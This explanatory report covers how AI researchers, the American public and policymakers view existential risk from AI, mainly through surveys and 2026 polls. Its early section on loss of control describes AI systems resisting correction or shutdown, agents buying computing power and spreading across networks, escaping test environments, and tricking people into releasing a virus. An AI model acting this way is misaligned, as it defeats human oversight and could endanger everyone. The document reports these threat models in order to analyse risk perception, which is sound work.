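# How the public and policymakers understand existential risk from AI, and which government bodies work on it

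## What is meant by existential risk from AI?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and other leaders of AI companies signed a statement that ranked the "risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* Since then, pollsters have asked the public about this risk, and legislators and officials have had to decide whether and how to respond, but they have not all had the same danger in mind.

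Extinction, the narrowest of the terms, means that no humans are left. Existential risk also covers a world in which people survive but can never recover, for example because AI systems, or a dictator who commands them, hold all power permanently. Catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of extinction, and definitions of "very large" vary widely. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, set its threshold at more than one million deaths or $100 billion in losses, according to NDTV. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, asked about the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. The MIT group could therefore count a cyberattack that killed nobody as a catastrophe, while a pandemic that killed 500 million people would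 fall below the Institute's threshold. An estimate of the probability of "AI catastrophe" means little unless the reader knows which threshold was used. Some legislatures have since written their own thresholds into law.

### Misuse, loss of control and gradual loss of influence

Misuse means that people use AI to do deliberate harm on a scale they could not otherwise reach. The usual examples are an engineered virus and a cyberattack on essential services, where AI supplies the knowledge or labour that a small group lacks. NDTV reports that Anthropic and Google have both disclosed attempts to use their models to develop biological weapons. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that a design can easily be turned into a working pathogen. He explained in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse,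 according to some researchers* that sequence, temperature and order all have to be right, and that a single error makes the process fail. Xing was talking about an AI system working by itself, but a human group would face similar difficulty in the laboratory. Most misuse would be catastrophic rather than existential, because survivors could rebuild. The exceptions are a weapon that leaves no survivors and a group that uses AI to seize power permanently.

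Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. The argument that this could happen is roughly that developers train a system to pursue goals but cannot reliably check which goals it has learned. A system with the wrong goal would be less likely to achieve it if people corrected the system or switched it off, so training could produce a system that avoids both. If it is also more capable than the people overseeing it, it may succeed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) summarises a version sketched by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, in which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the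 very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

A single scenario can involve both misuse and loss of control. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts of AI development, told Scripps News that a much smarter system could trick a person into building and releasing a virus. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, objected in the same article that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that these are not. Her objection applies most strongly to the dates and percentages. Some of the steps toward a loss of control can be tested. For example, an evaluator can check whether an agent breaks out of a closed environment or interferes with an attempt to shut it down. But no experiment can settle in advance whether those steps would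 ever lead to extinction.

People could gradually lose influence to AI even if nobody misuses it and no AI system resists human control. Companies, armies and governments hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or faster, and competitors that refuse fall behind. Each step may look sensible to those who take it. Over time, governments and firms depend less on people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so people lose the bargaining power that this dependence gave them. Eventually they may be unable to take the decisions back, even if there was no clear moment when they lost them. One AI researcher, answering a survey, described the fear as the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable and general. Because there may be no attack or death toll, this is the hardest of the dangers to describe in a law or a poll question.

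### Four tests for a government body

Pollsters, legislators and the ministers who set up agencies each pick from this list, and often they pick only one item. A pollster may ask about "the end of the human race", which leaves out a future in which humanity survives without power. Legislators who measure harm in deaths or dollars cover misuse well but barely cover gradual loss of influence. An office that tests whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent may never test whether the model would resist shutdown. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who chairs the International AI Safety Report, telling Canada's House of Commons in March that nobody should release a dangerous model that "can be used against us or that could evade human control". A minister could agree with him about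 misuse, do nothing about loss of control, and still truthfully claim to be concerned about AI risk.

Four questions cut through most of this when one asks whether a government body really works on existential risk:

1. Does its mandate name the risk? The mandate is the law, order or instruction that sets the body's tasks. "AI safety" or "national security" is too vague to count. Extinction, loss of control, or a plain description of either would count.
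2. Does it do technical work on the risk? Testing whether a model can copy itself, deceive its overseers or guide a novice towards a pathogen is technical work. Hosting a conference about such things is not.
3. Can it compel companies? A body may be able to demand documents, delay a release or impose a fine, or it may depend on what companies agree to show it. AI safety and security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, mostly depend on agreement.
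4. What staff and money does it have?

In practice, an institute may employ excellent engineers but have no power over anyone, while a regulator that can impose large fines may have no staff who can test a model.

### What AI researchers think

The most quoted figures on expert opinion come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that earlier editions of its survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts collected answers for the latest edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, it wrote to researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake.

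Each respondent sees one of three versions of the central question, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists all three. The basic version asks how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second adds a 100-year limit. The third asks only about such outcomes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI.

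The median answer to the basic version was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Across all three versions combined, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The doubling of the median overstates the change, because people answer such questions in round numbers and the median tends to jump between 5 and 10. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 mean as 16.2%, and the mean rose only to 18.3%.

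These estimates include outcomes other than extinction, although headlines about the 2023 edition presented them as estimates of extinction alone. AI Impacts concedes that it cannot tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 edition of the survey after reading the questions. He argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them presuppose the danger. For some, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, and he said that almost any answer given on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not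 specify how extinction would happen. Grace replied that it matters whether most researchers consider the risk a real concern, and that at least one survey ought to find out.

Dietterich is right about some of the questions, but the three versions quoted above contain no such assumption, and a respondent who thinks the idea absurd can enter zero. AI Impacts also found in 2023 that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else, so committed worriers did not produce that figure. The objection still holds in that nobody can check such numbers, and they change with the wording. The *FAQ* cites a study in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that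 this result would hold up elsewhere. Even so, the 10% is better read as a sign that many researchers do not dismiss the danger than as a measurement of it.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of researchers who had recently published AI papers. The survey ran in June and July 2024 and did not ask for probabilities. The team analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4% of the people invited. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answers were deliberate malicious use (10.6%), misuse in a looser sense (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

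*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the 3.4% as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. It is a weaker corrective than it seems, because "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were counted as separate worries, and both belong at least partly to existential risk as defined here. Together the three come to about 8%, or somewhat less, because a single answer could fall under several headings. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. No single worry dominated, and a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

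So the two surveys do not contradict each other, and smaller studies show how the same people can hold both attitudes. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 researchers and engineers. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Field found that opinions clustered around two views of AI, as a tool that people can always switch off and as an agent that may prevent them from doing so. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose their top three concerns for the period to 2030 from a list of 24. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

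Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than staff of the leading AI companies. AI Impacts probably under-counts these staff because their companies publish less than they used to.

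All of these answers also predate the events of summer 2026. Among AI Impacts' December 2024 respondents, 34% preferred faster AI progress, 34% slower, and 29% the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Support for slowing down may have grown, but the comparison cannot prove it because different people answered a different question.

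### How to read a poll on the subject

A prompted question names a danger and asks people to react to it, while an open question lets them name dangers in their own words. Prompted questions produce higher numbers because they bring the danger to mind, and agreeing that it is worrying takes no effort. When AI Impacts gave researchers a list of scenarios, 46% said that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only about one in twelve of the London team's respondents volunteered a similar concern. Samples and wording differ, but the format explains much of a gap this wide. Open questions understate concern, because they miss every worry that a person holds but does not put first.

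Salience is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues. A voter may sincerely tell a pollster that AI could end humanity and then choose a candidate based on food prices. Politicians respond more to what decides people's votes than to their poll answers, which is why there can be very little legislation on AI risk even when a large majority expresses concern in a prompted poll.

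Sampling error is the difference between a sample and the whole population that arises by chance, from which people the pollster happened to reach. In a random sample of 1,000 people, it stays within about three percentage points 19 times out of 20. A change between two polls of that size has to exceed about four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Figures for subgroups, such as voters under 30, are even less reliable.

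A poll's margin of error, often "plus or minus three points", covers only chance. The wording of the question and who chooses to answer it can matter far more. Before the talks began at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organisers asked their audience a question very close to AI Impacts' basic version. The median answer was about 50%, ten times what researchers had given in 2023. The wording was slightly different and more than two years had passed, but the simplest explanation is that people who choose to attend an event about extinction are not typical of other people.

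## How many people think AI could end humanity?

In polls from September and October 2026, roughly a third of American adults gave a strong answer about the threat from AI, for example that the risk of extinction is "high" or that they are "very concerned". Including milder answers raises the share to between three-fifths and three-quarters. These polls are a better guide to national opinion than the Harvard event, whose audience had sought out the subject, but the results still depend heavily on the wording of the question and on which answers a journalist adds together.

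### The American polls of autumn 2026

The polls were taken at an unusual time, when most respondents had probably just come across warnings from inside the AI industry. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called on the leading companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. By 20 September, 69% of Americans had followed the news of such calls, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

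Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for the news outlet Politico between 13 and 15 September, asking them to rate the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one. *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, from the Polish outlet Interia, adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none. The remaining 15% chose none of these five answers, presumably because they did not know.

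Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The margin of error was 2.2 points for the whole sample and larger for each group of voters, but if each group had about 600 people, chance is unlikely to explain a ten-point gap. Trump has dismissed the warnings about existential risk, so a majority of his voters disagree with him on this point.

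Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the party figures for each answer. The share who called the destruction of humanity almost certain was 17% in both camps. The difference came mainly from the next answer down, "significant", which 26% of Harris voters chose and 17% of Trump voters. (Its figures add up to 72% and 61%, slightly more than the totals reported elsewhere.)

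Quinnipiac University asked adults how concerned they were, rather than how large they thought the risk was. In its poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity* reports a sample of 1,202 adults, surveyed from 24 to 27 September, and a margin of error of 3.5 points. Quinnipiac normally has live interviewers call randomly generated phone numbers, as in its July survey of voters (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

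Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more. Humans using AI to harm humanity (misuse) was chosen by 52%, and autonomous AI agents harming humanity (loss of control) by 33%. The question forced a choice, so the 33% are not the only people who fear autonomous agents. "Harm to humanity" also covers much more than threats to human survival.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to harm others. CBS and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. The poll did not measure belief in extinction, because "harm" could mean anything from fraud to mass death. But respondents could worry about both AI acting on its own and people misusing it, and most did, so the result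 complements Quinnipiac's forced-choice question.

The AI researchers in the University College London survey also named misuse more often than loss of control. Both groups therefore fear some outcomes that would be catastrophic but not existential.

ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. Their sample was probably the best of the season. It came from a probability-based panel, whose members Ipsos selects at random instead of letting people sign up. The margin of error was two points, or 2.8 for questions that only half the sample answered. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries ABC's report, says that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), many jobs disappearing (65%), people losing the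 ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%).

Of the answers in these polls, the one about decisions comes closest to the gradual loss of influence described earlier, but the match is loose because respondents may have been thinking only of students who cannot write an essay without a chatbot. Still, nearly twice as many people saw a high risk of this kind of dependence as saw a high risk of extinction.

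ABC's party gap was wider than Politico's: 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. But Democrats and Republicans were 30 points apart on inequality, compared with 16 on extinction. General questions about AI also divide the parties more than extinction does. In September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). CBS found that views on AI in its poll did not closely follow partisanship or age.

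### From 17% to 78% in a single poll

Headlines about Politico's poll can differ depending on which of its five answers the writer combines. In the poll, 17% of Americans called the destruction of humanity almost certain. Adding those who saw a significant risk gives 37%, and adding those who saw a moderate risk gives 63%. Including those who saw a very small risk, 78% think there is at least some danger.

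According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, Politico wrote that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Taken literally, that wording fits the 78% figure, because even people who see a very small risk think AI could destroy humanity. Interia described the same 63% as people who see a serious threat, although 26 of those 63 points came from respondents who picked "moderate". Landymore's headline describes a majority of Americans as "terrified", but respondents rated a risk, not their feelings.

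The labels are also vague. "Moderate" and "significant" had no numbers attached, so two people who both put the chance at 5% could pick different answers. In everyday speech, "risk" also mixes how likely something is with how bad it would be. One respondent may call a 1% chance of extinction a significant risk because everybody would die, while another may call it very small because it probably will not happen.

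Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't necessarily reflect more believers than Politico's 63%, because Politico asked how likely extinction is and Quinnipiac asked how concerned people are. A parent who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could consistently answer "very small" to Politico and "very concerned" to Quinnipiac. Quinnipiac's question also makes it easy to express concern, since it describes future systems that only "could potentially threaten" survival.

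Differences in how many people gave no answer could also explain the gap. Quinnipiac got a usable answer from 98% of respondents, but 15% of Politico's picked none of the five options. Among those who answered, about 74% chose at least "moderate" in the Politico poll and about 74% were at least "somewhat concerned" in the Quinnipiac poll. That match is partly luck, but the treatment of undecided people can evidently move a headline figure by ten points.

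The answer scale also affects the results. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) asked 1,509 adults that summer how concerned they were about "AI dominating humans", and reported that 69% were concerned. That total combines the 21% who were extremely concerned, the 20% who were very concerned and the 28% who were somewhat concerned. The only other choices were "not at all concerned" (25%) and "unfamiliar with this topic" (5%). Someone who was slightly worried had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all", and choosing "somewhat" counted them among the 69%. Quinnipiac's scale is fairer because it has two answers on each side.

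Polls about likelihood vary just as much. In a 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", as Android Central reports. In early summer 2026, only 27% of registered voters told The Argument, a US magazine, that human extinction from AI was likely (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The second poll covered registered voters rather than all adults, but that would hardly halve the figure. The wording probably explains more of the gap, because "destroy humanity" could include the ruin of civilisation, while "go extinct" is quite definite.

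The polls agree better if one separates strong answers from mild ones:

| Poll | What respondents rated | Strong answers | Strong and milder answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 37% (almost certain or significant) | 63% (adding moderate) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% (very) | 73% (adding somewhat) |
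| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% (high) | – |
| Verasight, summer 2025 | Concern about AI dominating humans | 41% (extremely or very) | 69% (adding somewhat) |

The strong answers all fall between 33% and 41%, even though the pollsters used different samples and questions. Some of that agreement may be coincidence, since Verasight asked about domination, and a year earlier. Still, "about a third" is a safer summary of American opinion than "two-thirds" or "three-quarters", because the milder categories include many people who have no firm view and choose the middle of the scale.

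### Earlier tests of the questions

Some pollsters have tested whether their own questions create the concern. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. But two earlier questions might have made respondents more worried. One was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and the other, about a pause in AI development, mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity".

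After comments from the press and on social media, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause further down. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, and it listed AI alongside eight other possible causes. Respondents could also say that AI could not possibly end humanity, in which case YouGov did not ask how concerned they were. Ten percent called it impossible, 18% were very concerned and 28% were somewhat concerned, so the total who were concerned was again 46%.

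This is good evidence that the first result did not simply come from leading questions. It is weaker evidence that question order has no effect, because YouGov changed several things at once. Removing the mention of "profound risks" may have lowered concern, while opening with the question about the end of humanity may have raised it. A sample of 1,000 would also be too small to detect a difference of two or three points.

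The second poll did uncover another problem. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without mentioning a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about particular causes, and concern rose to 66% for both nuclear weapons and world war, 53% for a pandemic and 52% for climate change. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who worries about nuclear weapons ending humanity must also worry about humanity ending. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than the general one that includes it. Any question that names AI as a cause will raise concern in the same way, wherever it appears in the poll.

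Some people will tell a pollster they are concerned about almost anything. In YouGov's poll, a quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes listed. AI came fifth, at 46%, which was 21 points above alien invasion. The concern about AI is therefore more than a habit of agreeing with pollsters, but not all of the 46% should count as considered opinion.

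YouGov also found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. People who often used AI tools were more concerned (63%) than people who never used them (37%), which may be partly because younger adults use the tools more.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also polled Americans in 2023, asking which cause was most likely to make humans extinct. An estimated 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war, the most common answer. AI ranked below all four of the other specific threats on the list, including a pandemic at 8%. The 4% is compatible with YouGov's 46%, because respondents could pick only one cause, and someone concerned about AI could still think nuclear war more likely.

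Rethink Priorities also asked Americans to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was near 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%. The two differ because many people answered at or near 1%, while the rest gave answers ranging from 5% to near certainty, so half of the sample gave about 15% or more. A journalist could therefore report that the typical American sees a one-in-seven chance of extinction, or that the most common estimate is one in a hundred.

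The public's median is close to the 10% that AI researchers later gave in the AI Impacts survey. Both groups probably chose from the same few round numbers, so the similarity doesn't confirm either estimate. Some people also answer 50% when they mean that they have no idea, which pulls the public's median up.

### How firmly people hold these beliefs

A settled belief is one that a person held before the pollster asked, would repeat a month later and uses when thinking about other things. The polls above asked each respondent only once, so they cannot show how many people would give the same answer again. The best available check is whether respondents' answers fit with their other beliefs.

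People's answers about extinction often fit poorly with their other views on AI. In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and only 31% expected more harm than good, yet the median estimate of the chance of extinction was near 15%. Someone who took a 15% chance of extinction seriously would need to expect enormous benefits to think AI would do more good than harm. In the 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll, 60% thought it likely that AI would become advanced enough to help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change. Since 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, at least 13% must have thought both. Both could be true, since AI could cure cancer before destroying humanity, but it is more natural to think that some people found each statement plausible as they read it. In The Argument's poll, most of the voters who considered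 extinction likely did not rank AI among their top issues.

Another difficulty is that Politico's question had no deadline, so "almost certain" could refer to the next ten years or the next ten thousand. Answers can depend heavily on the time frame. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 18% of respondents thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, from any cause, and 51% thought so for the next thousand years. Some of the 17% who told Politico that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity may believe only that humanity will end eventually, which would give them little reason to want a new law this year.

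That 17% is probably the least reliable number in the Politico poll. It was the same among Harris and Trump voters, although the two groups differed on the answer just below it. The belief may have nothing to do with party, or people in both parties may have picked the most extreme option because they were clicking carelessly or wanted to register their anger at the technology. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

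Many respondents may also be repeating what they recently heard from people who seem knowledgeable. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These views are consistent if people find a warning more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. But beliefs that people adopt from leaders they distrust could weaken quickly if those leaders changed their message.

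The polls show much more clearly that few Americans reject the idea outright. Only 7% told Politico that there was no risk. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 10% called the end of humanity through AI impossible, and 11% told Quinnipiac that they were not concerned at all. Verasight's figure was 25%, but its scale had no milder way to express a lack of concern. Perhaps a tenth of the public dismisses the subject as fantasy, but it would be wrong to conclude that two-thirds of voters are convinced that AI will kill them.

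### Outside the United States

Politico, Quinnipiac and ABC surveyed only Americans, and the large international surveys mostly cover topics other than whether AI could end humanity. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Across those countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. About half of adults in the United States, Australia and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea.

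These answers do not show how many people believe AI could cause extinction, because someone who fears losing a job and someone who fears for the human race would both tell Pew that they were more concerned than excited. The survey included Britain, Australia and several members of the European Union, but it has no figure for any of them comparable to the 33% of Americans who see a high risk of extinction. It does suggest that Americans are among the more worried populations, so their answers may not hold elsewhere.

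Pew did not poll in China, but the polling company Ipsos did in 2024. 83% of its Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was online and therefore more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Even a representative sample's answers would not show how many people in China think AI could end humanity, because people can like AI products and still fear where the technology is heading, as many Americans did in a 2023 Rethink Priorities poll.

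## How much does the worry count when people rank issues, choose policies and vote?

The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain reports that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and also ranked AI in their top two issues. The other 4% who ranked it there were presumably concerned about something else, such as jobs or electricity bills. So roughly 7% of the people who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes both shares uncertain, but thinking extinction likely seems to have made hardly any difference to how highly voters ranked AI.

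### Why the belief rarely becomes a priority

Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. Their poll offers some support for this, as voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI.

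Answers about jobs fit this explanation too. In March, seven in ten Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would cut jobs. Yet in a Gallup survey reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Gallup asked about technology in general, so the figure for AI alone might have been even lower. Many people evidently expect the losses to affect somebody else. Extinction would affect everyone, but voters who think it is far off can put it aside just as easily.

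A second explanation is that people feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Most people also doubt that the government can control it. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67% have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. In a poll described in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in federal regulation, a share that has barely changed since 2023.

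But distrust alone cannot explain why AI ranks so low, because voters also distrust the government on issues they rank highly. Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump*, a Romanian account of the Associated Press's election survey, reports that three-quarters of voters disapproved of Congress, yet about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important problem.

The third possibility is that many people who call extinction likely don't really believe it. The inconsistent answers in earlier polls suggest this, as does the tiny difference in The Argument's poll between those who call extinction likely and everyone else. But people who firmly expected extinction in the distant future would produce the same pattern.

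More immediate fears about AI did not become priorities either, so any explanation has to cover more than extinction. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, says that in April 51.9% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process, making it the third most common fear in the survey. A month later, only 1% of likely voters in competitive House districts chose AI as the issue that should be Congress's top priority, according to Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026). Government corruption, the most common fear in the Chapman survey at 61.1%, was the top priority of 15% of those voters.

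An issue that most people would rank third or fourth scores low on questions that allow only one or two choices. In the Navigator survey, just 2% chose the conflict with Iran. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that by late October the Iran war was among voters' leading concerns, along with the economy and healthcare. The war may have grown in importance over the summer, but the question format probably explains part of the difference.

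### Issue rankings after the September warnings

The public warnings from AI company staff in September did not make AI voters' top concern. The Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) surveyed 5,062 adults between 28 September and 4 October. Half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, compared with 74% for the price of petrol and energy, 73% for food and consumer goods, 69% for healthcare and 66% for housing. In the same month, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, according to *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026). On the eve of the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that a survey by AP-NORC, the Associated Press's polling partnership with the University of Chicago, also put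 the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

These polls used different questions from The Argument's, so they cannot show whether its 6% had risen by the autumn. The polls do indicate that AI was competing for people's concern with a sharp rise in the cost of living. In January, before the conflict with Iran, 43% of people had been very concerned about energy prices.

### What people want done

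Most Americans want AI development to slow down. How many want it to stop depends on which answers a poll offers. Politico's pollster asked people to choose between pausing development to reduce the risks and continuing it. Blaze Media reports that 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know. In the September poll by CBS News and YouGov, very few people wanted AI stopped completely, and the most common preference was to slow it down.

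In a late September Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 30% of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic account of the poll.

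These results are compatible because the polls offered different choices. Politico offered no middle option, so people who wanted slower progress had to choose between a pause and carrying on. Quinnipiac's "stop" was temporary and covered only powerful systems, whereas CBS described an end to AI development altogether. Perhaps three-quarters of the public would like AI companies to go more slowly, between a third and a half would accept a temporary halt, and hardly anyone wants to give AI up.

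The Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September used milder wording. The Straits Times reports that 55% of respondents thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Almost a third were unsure or gave no answer, which suggests that many people who favour a slowdown when offered a list have not thought much about it.

Most Americans already thought AI was developing too fast before the warnings. In AP-NORC's September poll, 64% said it was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% already said "too quickly" in February, and a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist found 65% around 1 June. The pollsters treated undecided people differently, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but there is no sign that the summer's incidents with AI agents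 added many people to this majority.

The parties may have moved apart between YouGov's poll and AP-NORC's. In YouGov's, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so, the Los Angeles Times reports. Republicans may have followed Trump, who had come out against slowing down, but two polls with different samples cannot prove this. Politico's results show a similar split, with Harris voters favouring a pause by 58% to 28% and Trump voters divided almost evenly, 44% to 40%.

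### China and the price of slowing down

Few of these questions mention a drawback. Quinnipiac mentioned one when it asked about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". According to the Quinnipiac University Poll release, 86% supported the requirement and 9% opposed it. But more than three-quarters of the same people wanted development to slow down or stop anyway, so most of them saw slower development as a benefit.

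Competition with other countries is a better test, because many Americans do care about it. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said it was more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports an earlier Fox News poll, from December 2025, in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage the risks and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. AP-NORC asked respondents to rate each aim separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said so about competing with China.

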